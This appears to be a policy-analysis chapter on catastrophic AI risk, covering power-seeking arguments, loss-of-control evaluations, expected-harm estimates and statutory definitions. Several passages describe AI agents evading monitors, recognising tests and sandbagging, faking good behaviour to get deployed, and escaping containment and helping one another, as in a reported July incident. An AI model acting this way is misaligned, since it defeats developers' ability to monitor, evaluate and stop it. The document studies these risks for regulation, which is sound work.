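An engineer can test most of these abilities. The goal is much harder to establish, because AI systems have no long record of motives like the one criminals have. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
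|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
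| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. As with Tokson's three steps, the list of premises is more useful to a legislator than the combined probability.

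Much of the dispute concerns the third premise, and Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly choosing or fully understanding the goals that result. A system might also behave well during tests because doing so gets it deployed. But training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might remove most of the problem, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to use systems they cannot trust. Carlsmith admits that he finds it hard to judge how difficult the problem is.

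The fifth premise depends on whether people would react in time. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before a really damaging one, and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. These corrections might still fail if AI improved too quickly, if safer systems lost out to cheaper, riskier ones, or if a system behaved well for years after deployment because misbehaving openly was not yet worth the risk.

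The July incident does not settle these questions. Whether someone sees it as an early version of the danger or only as a badly designed test may depend on whether they accept the third premise. The disagreement also affects which rules they would support. Most of Chin's safeguards against a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI apply before the system exists, such as halting development when models come close to a dangerous level of automated research. That rule is hard to justify to someone who thinks the third premise is false.

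Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026. It argues that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it tries to avoid the question of how the catastrophe would happen. It currently concentrates on two of these mechanisms, the company's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use. To examine monitoring, Meta gives a model a main task and a conflicting side task. If the model can do both with little loss of performance on the main task, Meta checks whether the model can find the monitoring system and get around it unnoticed.

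Some older premises become easier to test this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists some systems' ability to distinguish training from deployment as a precondition for dangerous power-seeking. Meta runs a similar test, checking whether a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour to look compliant. A regulator could require such tests without having to determine the model's goals.

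The reason for requiring these tests is still open to dispute. Meta simply assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended. A critic could accept that the tests measure something real and still ask why a company should pay to prevent a harm when nobody has traced how the monitor's failure would lead to it.

Meta also defines loss of control more strictly than many people would. Its definition applies only when humans have lost the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system and have no feasible way to regain it. The July incident would not qualify, because OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. In April 2026, three months before those agents escaped from their test environment, Meta had left AI that escapes containment for further research, saying it lacked mature ways to assess it. Other companies had also made little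 progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks and found mostly research plans rather than measures against loss of control.

### Whether any concrete story can be right

Some researchers avoid writing detailed accounts of AI catastrophe because any concrete story is almost certainly wrong. An expert will find a mistake in it, and readers may then dismiss the whole concern. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong.

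The objection is correct about individual stories, but someone who rightly doubts each one could still be wrong to ignore them all. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 3%. If there are ten such stories and at most one can come true, the chance that one of them does is about 31%. If the stories were independent instead, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 27%.

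Lawmakers therefore have a reason to target steps that many stories share. A rule that blocks a step found in only one story removes at most 3 percentage points of risk. If all ten stories include an agent escaping from its developer's computers, a measure that halves the chance of escape cuts the total from about 31% to 16%, provided the agent has no other way to continue. In the two examples above, the gang and the agent both have to break into computers undetected, so faster software repairs and better detection of intruders would help against either one.

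The calculation is easy to abuse. A writer could turn one story into ten by changing which city loses power, and the ten versions together would be no more likely than the original. Stories can also share a mistake, so if Carlsmith's third premise is false, every story that relies on it becomes much less likely.

Breaking an argument into steps can also make a risk look too low. Carlsmith warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall estimate. He still got about 5% when he condensed his six premises into three, but he doubted that condensing them removed the bias. He also treats his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. A legislator who hears that a particular scenario is unlikely should therefore ask how many other scenarios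 lead to the same outcome, and what they have in common.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some dangers have no single moment at which the harm happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and governments. Kulveit's essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* summarises the reasoning, which is that institutions serve people largely because they need them. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and that reason would weaken if AI did most of the work.

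Kulveit and colleagues add that the effects could reinforce one another. Companies that gained economic power could use it to influence culture and politics, and the political changes could give them more economic power. They conclude that people might lose their influence for good, which they consider an existential catastrophe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, agrees with its point about culture. In the past, cultures could not stray far from what kept people productive, and therefore alive, but that limit would disappear once AI replaced human labour.

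The six steps are hard to apply to this danger from the start, because the outcome, "people lose influence," has no clear threshold. The actors include anyone who buys a cheaper or better service, such as a firm that replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations, or a reader who prefers machine-written articles. Each decision is legal and may well be sensible, and no investigator could say which of them caused the loss of control.

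The danger also fits Meta's criteria poorly. A permanent loss of influence could count as irremediable, but nobody can simulate decades of social change in a test of one model. Meta lists a smaller version of this danger for further research, in which staff rely on AI for so long that they lose the skill to supervise it.

Chin also has difficulty classifying gradual loss of control, and the paper's text and summary table differ on two of the seven dimensions. In Chin's example, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford basic necessities. Regulators would struggle to act early because most people want the capability that starts the process. Chin therefore puts most of the safeguards later, in how society adopts AI and meets the needs of people without work.

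Chin's historical comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to erase almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Automated trading had taken years to spread, so a slow change did lead to sudden damage. But regulators could date, measure and investigate the crash, whereas gradual disempowerment might never produce an event like that.

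*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But an AI industry that damaged the economy and the state might also lose the investment and stable institutions it needs to keep improving.

Others think people would notice the problem. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a government could ask them whether a planned reform would leave citizens powerless, and choose a different one if the answer was yes. Defenders of the argument reply that good advice may be impossible to follow. An AI might recommend rebuilding the whole system of government, or tell a company to stop automating while its competitors carry on.

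A related criticism is that a slow process leaves time for lawsuits, newspapers and elections to correct it. This is persuasive for the early stages, but it assumes that people keep control of the courts, media and governments, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

The step from powerlessness to extinction needs more support than the earlier steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the longer version of the paper, quotes a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and humanity then dies out. Critics answer that AI systems working for different owners would often oppose one another, and that some people would survive without depending on this technology. Defenders of the argument point out that humans have wiped out many species without planning to.

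A legislature could still measure some of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It could require yearly figures on the share of national income that goes to wages and on the number of government decisions that no person reviews. The figures would show a trend, as NASA's percentages do for asteroids, although nobody knows what level would be dangerous. The legislature could also require a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or ordering a military strike. An inspector could enforce that rule because a named official would be responsible for each decision, but the rule would not apply to the firm that replaced its accountants with AI.

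## Estimating expected harm and setting a threshold

A threat model can show how a criminal group might use AI to black out a region, but not how often such attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do. Lawmakers need at least rough estimates of both to decide how much protection to require. For misuse, researchers usually estimate expected harm by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its damage and adding the results. In the simplest version, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the share that succeed and by the average damage per success. They do this calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

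Imagine 100 criminal groups that each attempt two cyberattacks a year. Without AI, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $20 million in damage. That makes 10 successes and $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 8%, there are 16 successes and $320 million in damage, so AI adds $120 million a year.

The rise of three percentage points is the least certain estimate. If the rise were one point, AI would add $40 million a year, and if it were ten points, $400 million. AI might also make attacks so easy that each group tries three times a year. The extra attempts alone would add $100 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $120 million. Together they would add $280 million, more than the sum of the two, because the extra attempts would also succeed more often.

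The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to set a threshold, once a legislature has decided how much added harm to tolerate. That decision is political and can't be calculated. If the limit were $100 million a year, the AI model could raise the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Researchers would then find the test score at which a model gives attackers that much help and use it as the capability threshold. An inspector can check a test score before a model is released, when the damage can't yet be measured.

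Much of this approach comes from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), in which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended expected harm as the common unit for misuse. They wanted officials and companies to use these estimates to help choose capability thresholds, not as the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

### From a test score to a range of damage

Murray and colleagues turned the idea into a fuller procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). An analyst starts with threat models of representative scenarios, estimates the harm without AI, picks measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, estimates how much AI changes each step of a scenario, and combines the results.

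The indicators are usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. A useful benchmark leaves room for better scores, has produced similar results when independent testers ran it, and measures something close to the danger. The best models solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so it no longer leaves enough room for better scores.

A benchmark score does not directly measure crime, so experts have to estimate how the two are related. An analyst might ask them how often a moderately skilled gang would get into a company's network with help from a model that solves half the problems on a test. Each expert gives a range. The analyst then uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times.

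In the invented example, there might be 50 to 200 groups, a rise in success rate of 1 to 10 percentage points, and damage of $5 million to $50 million per attack. Combining the lowest values gives added harm of $5 million a year, and combining the highest gives $2 billion. A regulator can use a simulation to see how rarely such extremes coincide and to find, for instance, the amount that the added harm has a 90% chance of staying below.

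That figure is only right if the analyst has allowed for inputs that rise together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current risk models treat the inputs as independent, which can make the worst outcomes look too rare, just as ignoring common-cause failures can in reactor models.

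### A common threshold for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies expected harm to real AI models. Companies currently write their own thresholds, which outsiders struggle to compare, and a company with strict thresholds may lose business to one with looser thresholds. The paper therefore proposes minimum thresholds that every company could share and an auditor could check.

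They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from researchers who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

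They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, for another $19.2 billion. This estimate leaves out any help AI gives to the original 80 million attempts. If 12% of those succeeded too, phishing would cost a further $16 billion.

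Across all ten kinds of attack, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it online. The total depends heavily on who has access:

| Who can use the AI model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion without AI | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
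| Anyone, online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from state laws on catastrophic AI risk. But those laws apply the figure to a single incident, and most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes. A model could therefore add far more than $1 billion a year in harm without causing any event the laws would count as a catastrophe.

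The inputs are weak, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers assumed the figures for extra attempts and for the effect of restricting access. They also chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence of how much harm each kind causes. And they do not count the ways AI helps defenders, although companies already use it to filter phishing messages and find software flaws.

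Even so, the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the figures behind it. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from low-skill, high-volume attacks, about $18 billion in expected harm would remain. For the central estimate to fall below $1 billion, the number of extra attempts would have to be about 68 times smaller than assumed.

The conclusion about vetted customers is much more fragile. The estimated added harm of $0.32 billion is only about a factor of three below the $1 billion threshold, and it assumes that vetting removes more than 99% of the exposure. If vetting let through 5%, the added harm would be $3.4 billion. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to stay under the threshold, according to the paper. Auditors could test whether they do, for example by trying to open accounts with false identities.

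### The test behind the cyber threshold

The proposed threshold is based on a model's capabilities rather than a dollar amount. A model crosses the lowest level when it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network while processing no more than 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model from before April 2026 had completed it. The token limit matters because models got up to 59% better results when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million.

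Anterola and colleagues base this threshold on the change from no completed attacks to some, not on their expected-harm calculation, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. With no completed attacks, their estimate is still $49.9 billion a year because they leave their figures for simpler crimes unchanged. That is about fifty times the $1 billion line, so a limit on expected harm would apply well before a model could complete the simulated attack. The harm estimate is more useful for deciding who should have access to a model than for deciding which score should trigger safeguards.

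Chance also affects which models cross the threshold. To prevent one lucky success from putting a model over it, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses, the lower end is above zero after a single success, so this adds no protection. With few attempts, the test is also likely to miss a model that can succeed. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts and an 8% chance of failing all of fifty, so a law using this test would have to specify the number of attempts.

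### Why the biological estimate has no total

For biological weapons, the researchers use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't produce an estimate. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can estimate a normal success rate from past attacks or check a prediction against one.

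An attack would require several stages, some limited mainly by knowledge and others by materials and practical skill. Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if AI already makes planning almost certain to succeed, it can't help much more there, while a practical stage with a 1% chance of success has much more room to improve. The paper therefore calls for a threshold that reflects how much AI helps with the practical stages, which existing tests measure least well.

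Studies of the whole process have produced different results on how much AI helps. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans from teams with a language model and those from teams with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 raised experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These results can't establish a trend, because the samples were small, Anthropic gave no margins of error, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

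Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that could be used once better evidence exists. It would be met if, in at least a tenth of simulations, AI more than doubled the chance of a successful attack, with the improvement coming from the practical stages. There is not yet a set of expert estimates for each stage that several companies accept. Until there is, a legislature could fund the work of producing one or require companies to take part, but any numerical limit on expected casualties would be a guess.

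### A limit on the speed of AI progress

For automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, the paper proposes a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company would cross it if AI caused its models to improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper doesn't use expected harm here because automated AI research has no historical precedent and no single route to harm, although it could speed up every other danger and make loss of control more likely.

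The paper derived this rule from the thresholds that three companies had already published. It treats a fivefold speed-up for three months as roughly equivalent to a doubling for a year, because each produces 12 months of extra progress. Three months at five times the usual rate produces 15 months' worth of progress instead of three, and a year at double the usual rate produces 24 months' worth instead of 12.

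The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model the company had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. That rate was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year and did not cross the threshold.

An auditor could repeat that calculation quite easily, but a company could advance at four times the old rate for years without crossing the threshold. Faster progress might also come from buying more computers. The researchers reply that faster progress makes other dangers harder to manage whatever its cause, which is a fair reason to pay attention to it. Still, they have no evidence that a fivefold speed-up is dangerous and a fourfold one is safe.

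### Updating the estimate and adding new scenarios

Any fixed estimate will become outdated as AI models and defences improve. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to keep estimates current. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer updates the others.

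For instance, an analyst might think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can write expert-quality phishing messages. She gives a 60% chance that losses from phishing will double within a year if it can, and a 20% chance if it can't, so her overall estimate is 32%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones pass. The chance that it is capable rises to 66%, and the chance that losses double rises to 46%. If a law required an audit when the chance of losses doubling exceeded 40%, this result would trigger one.

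This is clearer than a threshold that depends on a word like "meaningful", and anyone who disagrees can see which probability to challenge. Analysts already use such networks for ship collisions and accidents at chemical plants, where serious events are also rare. But the number of probabilities needed for an effect doubles with each added cause that can be present or absent, so five causes require 32 and ten require 1,024. Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers changing their methods in response to new defences. And they don't settle the choice of 40%, which the paper calls "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

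A network also leaves out anything its designers haven't thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this gap by dividing catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risk, would then estimate how often each scenario would happen and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat this regularly and publish the results. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack.

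A scenario with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage would add $500 million to expected annual losses. If analysts who study only past events had a 20% chance of thinking of it, they would count $100 million of that on average. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that avoiding speculation leads to underestimates.

That conclusion depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out. The paper acknowledges that there is no "reality check" on the estimated losses from an event that hasn't happened. If every underwriter found the same story frightening and overestimated the damage, further rounds might only add more inflated figures. Keeping writers and underwriters independent may help avoid shared mistakes, but it can't show whose estimate is right.

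### Weak links in the evidence

All these methods rely on experts where data is missing, and very few people understand both a field such as hacking and the way AI is changing it. Some researchers have asked language models to play the experts, which is much cheaper. The models' answers sometimes match people's, but the method uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, some participants doubted the method, though there was strong interest in testing it.

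Harm without AI will probably become harder to estimate. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will find fewer attacks that they can be sure happened without it. In the invented example, researchers could no longer observe the original 5% success rate and would have to recreate it in experiments with volunteers who had no access to AI.

The inference from benchmarks to real harm is even weaker. A benchmark shows that an AI model has an ability, not how often criminals will use it or with what effect. For example, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack 60% of the time, but when Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the separate stages of a comparable attack, they got a success rate of 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. It matters less than it might in this case, because using the lower rate would reduce their total from $67.9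 billion to about $52 billion.

Analysts also leave out scenarios because they lack time or because nobody has thought of them. Concerns about coverage led many workshop participants to conclude that current totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. A minimum that is already too high can justify a restriction, but a low one can't show that a model is safe, which a company must do if a law puts the burden of proof on it.

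As with extinction forecasts, there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the totals against, but researchers can test parts of the calculation with uplift studies. If a study of novice hackers suggested that their success rate rises by two percentage points instead of three, the added harm in the invented example would fall from $120 million to $80 million a year.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

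Narayanan and Kapoor criticised extinction forecasts for making guesses look like measurements. A figure such as $67.9 billion is open to the same criticism, since some of its inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. Adding detail could make this worse, because a risk model with fifty guesses looks more scientific than one with five. An official would do better to say that the harm is probably in the tens of billions of dollars and to show which assumptions would change the decision.

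The criticism does have a reasonable answer for misuse with a clear route to harm. A company that objects to the cyber estimate can dispute the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage, and offer better data. Two risk models with different estimates of total damage may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. An agency could also use such a calculation in court, since it supplies the kind of loss estimate that Judge Collyer found missing in the MetLife case.

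Loss of control is much harder to treat this way. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but researchers have nothing similar for the ways people might lose control of an AI system. A company could still estimate part of the danger. If its agents carry out a million tasks a year and try to leave the computers they are allowed to use in one of every 10,000 tasks, and monitoring misses 2% of those attempts, the company should expect two escapes a year. It can count the tasks and measure the two rates in tests. The tests may be misleading, however, if agents behave differently when they recognise a test, or if they help one another as OpenAI's did in July.

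Estimates of the damage from an escape have no comparable evidence behind them. The damage could range from a limited loss of data, as at Hugging Face, to human extinction, which would amount to $80 quadrillion at the value US agencies put on a life. If one escape in a billion led to extinction, two escapes a year would add $160 million in expected harm annually. If one in a million did, they would add $160 billion. A regulator cannot determine from experiments or historical records which figure is closer, yet the choice would decide whether almost any safeguard was worth its cost. A regulator could still limit how often agents escape or monitoring fails, but would have to justify the limit without relying on an estimate of expected harm.

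## How statutes define catastrophic AI risk

Laws and bills on catastrophic AI risk in the United States specify how large a harm must be and list some ways an AI model might cause it, but they set no minimum probability. The European Union's law sets neither a minimum probability nor a figure for severity. Developers' lawyers therefore have to work out from the wording which dangers count, and a few words can decide whether a law applies to an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face.

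### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Finally, it included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so a court could have applied the law to a danger its drafters hadn't foreseen.

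Governor Newsom hardly discussed this definition in his veto message and objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions.

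A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models above the same computing threshold. It mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents, and it does not ban the release of any model. If such a law covers harmless models, their developers do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas under SB 1047 they might have had to keep those models off the market.

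New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition, then amended it in 2026 to follow California's. Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the bill, SB 315, as closely related to the California and New York laws, and names all three as laws the federal FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

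The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition from SB 53, in places word for word. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill, and on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

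| Text | Harm it describes | Models and developers it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or, for some causes, at least $500 million in damage | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
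| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Same figures, slightly different causes | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with higher revenue and spending | Not enacted; under revision |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | The most capable general-purpose models; presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

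The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The law's preamble gives examples such as major accidents, help with weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. The EU definition is far broader than any of the US definitions, and it leaves the European Commission to decide how serious an effect must be.

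### The FRONTIER definition, clause by clause

The July text defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm of the stated size. The definition covers development and use, so it can apply while a company is still training or testing a model, as OpenAI was in July.

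The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "foreseeable", a word that courts have long interpreted in negligence cases. Here it probably excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the bill gives no standard for deciding which risks are trivial.

The requirement that the model "materially contribute" is easier to meet than a requirement that it cause the harm alone. Suppose a group spends six months stuck on one step in making a nerve agent, and a model solves it in a day. The model has probably contributed materially, even though the group and its chemical suppliers did everything else. SB 1047's phrase, "materially enable", sounds a little stricter because it suggests that the harm depended on the model, but no court has compared the two phrases.

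The harm must include either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Nobody has to die to meet the first threshold, so badly broken legs for 51 people would be enough. Property can be intangible, but the bill excludes any fall in the value of shares. If AI trading programs caused another crash like the one in May 2010, which briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, that loss wouldn't count toward the $1 billion. It's less clear whether a shop's lost sales during a blackout would count as a loss of property.

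All of this harm must arise from a "single incident". An epidemic that began with one release of a virus would presumably qualify, even if the victims died over many months. A million separate $2,000 frauds would do $2 billion in damage but probably not qualify, even if the same model carried out all of them. The bill has no rule for cases in between, such as a piece of malware that hits a different hospital every week.

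The model must also do one of three things in the incident. The first is to give assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. SB 53 leaves out cyber weapons, and it would probably not cover the earlier example of a criminal gang that used a model to black out a region. People directed that attack, so it would not be autonomous conduct by the model, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. The FRONTIER Act would cover the attack if a court accepted that the gang's software was a "cyber weapon", another term the bill leaves undefined.

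The second possibility is that the model acts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual did it. Suppose a hospital lets a model adjust drug doses unsupervised, and one faulty update kills 60 patients. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because a nurse who made an honest mistake of that kind wouldn't be guilty of murder.

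The third is that the model evades the control of its developer or a user. This clause is closest to what Coxon and Hubinger fear. A regulator applying it need not show a crime, a weapon or any particular motive.

The bill then excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so a missile strike that the military lawfully plans with a model's help would not count. If the model escaped the military's control during the operation, a court would have to decide whether the danger still came from lawful activity. The third exclusion, for software combinations in which the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, seems only to repeat the main definition.

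### Severity without probability

The definition sets a minimum harm but no minimum probability, and it doesn't rank the risks that qualify by seriousness. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 51 people means about 0.05 expected deaths, while the same chance of killing everyone means 8 million. Both are catastrophic risks under the definition if they are foreseeable and material.

The FRONTIER Act does include probability in another definition, under which mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed outside assessors would apply this test to the largest developers. They would have to make the kind of estimate that the bill's main definition does not require, and the bill gives no method for doing so.

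Weighing a model's benefits against its expected damage is easy for a modest accident. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million and the benefits are 5,000 times larger. For extinction, the result depends on probability estimates that nobody can check. Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion at the value US agencies put on a life, so a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million would cancel the $50 billion in benefits. An assessor who put the chance at one in a million would have to fail the model, while one who put it at one in ten million could pass it.

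The test also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Read literally, it would let a developer offset 60 expected deaths with large enough savings for its customers. Cost-benefit analysis often works this way, but people may not expect it from a safety law that uses the word "acceptable".

### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

SB 1047 set a damage threshold of $500 million but gave no number for casualties. In 2025 the New York legislature set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and early versions of SB 53 did the same. The final SB 53 lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and kept the $1 billion. New York adopted these revised thresholds when it amended the RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors then used them for the whole country.

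None of these texts explains the figures. SB 53 opens with findings about the benefits and dangers of frontier AI but does not derive its figures from them. The FRONTIER Act has no findings between its title and its definitions, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan repeats the figures without giving a reason. Later users have mostly adopted the figures unchanged, as Anterola and colleagues did with the $1 billion figure in their proposal for cyber thresholds.

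The older pair of thresholds, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, happens to match how US agencies value lives, at about $10 million each. With the limit at 50 deaths, the thresholds no longer match, since 51 deaths are valued at $510 million. A legislature might reasonably care more about deaths than about property damage, and may simply have wanted a lower figure, though it is then hard to see why a serious injury should count as much as a death.

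One practical argument for figures of roughly this size is that they are high enough to exclude ordinary product failures and low enough that a court could one day hear evidence about an event that met them. That argument would justify a range, perhaps from a few dozen deaths to several hundred, but it can't establish that 50 is better than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, also used 50 deaths when it asked experts about AI disasters in 2026, but paired that figure with $100 billion in damage, a hundred times the statutory amount.

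The choice of threshold matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that could help someone kill 60 people with a contagious virus could probably help kill thousands, so raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 100 would change little. Losses from cyberattacks vary much more widely, and many of the worst may fall between $500 million and $1 billion. Doubling SB 1047's figure may have excluded many of those attacks from the law.

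### Choosing models by computation

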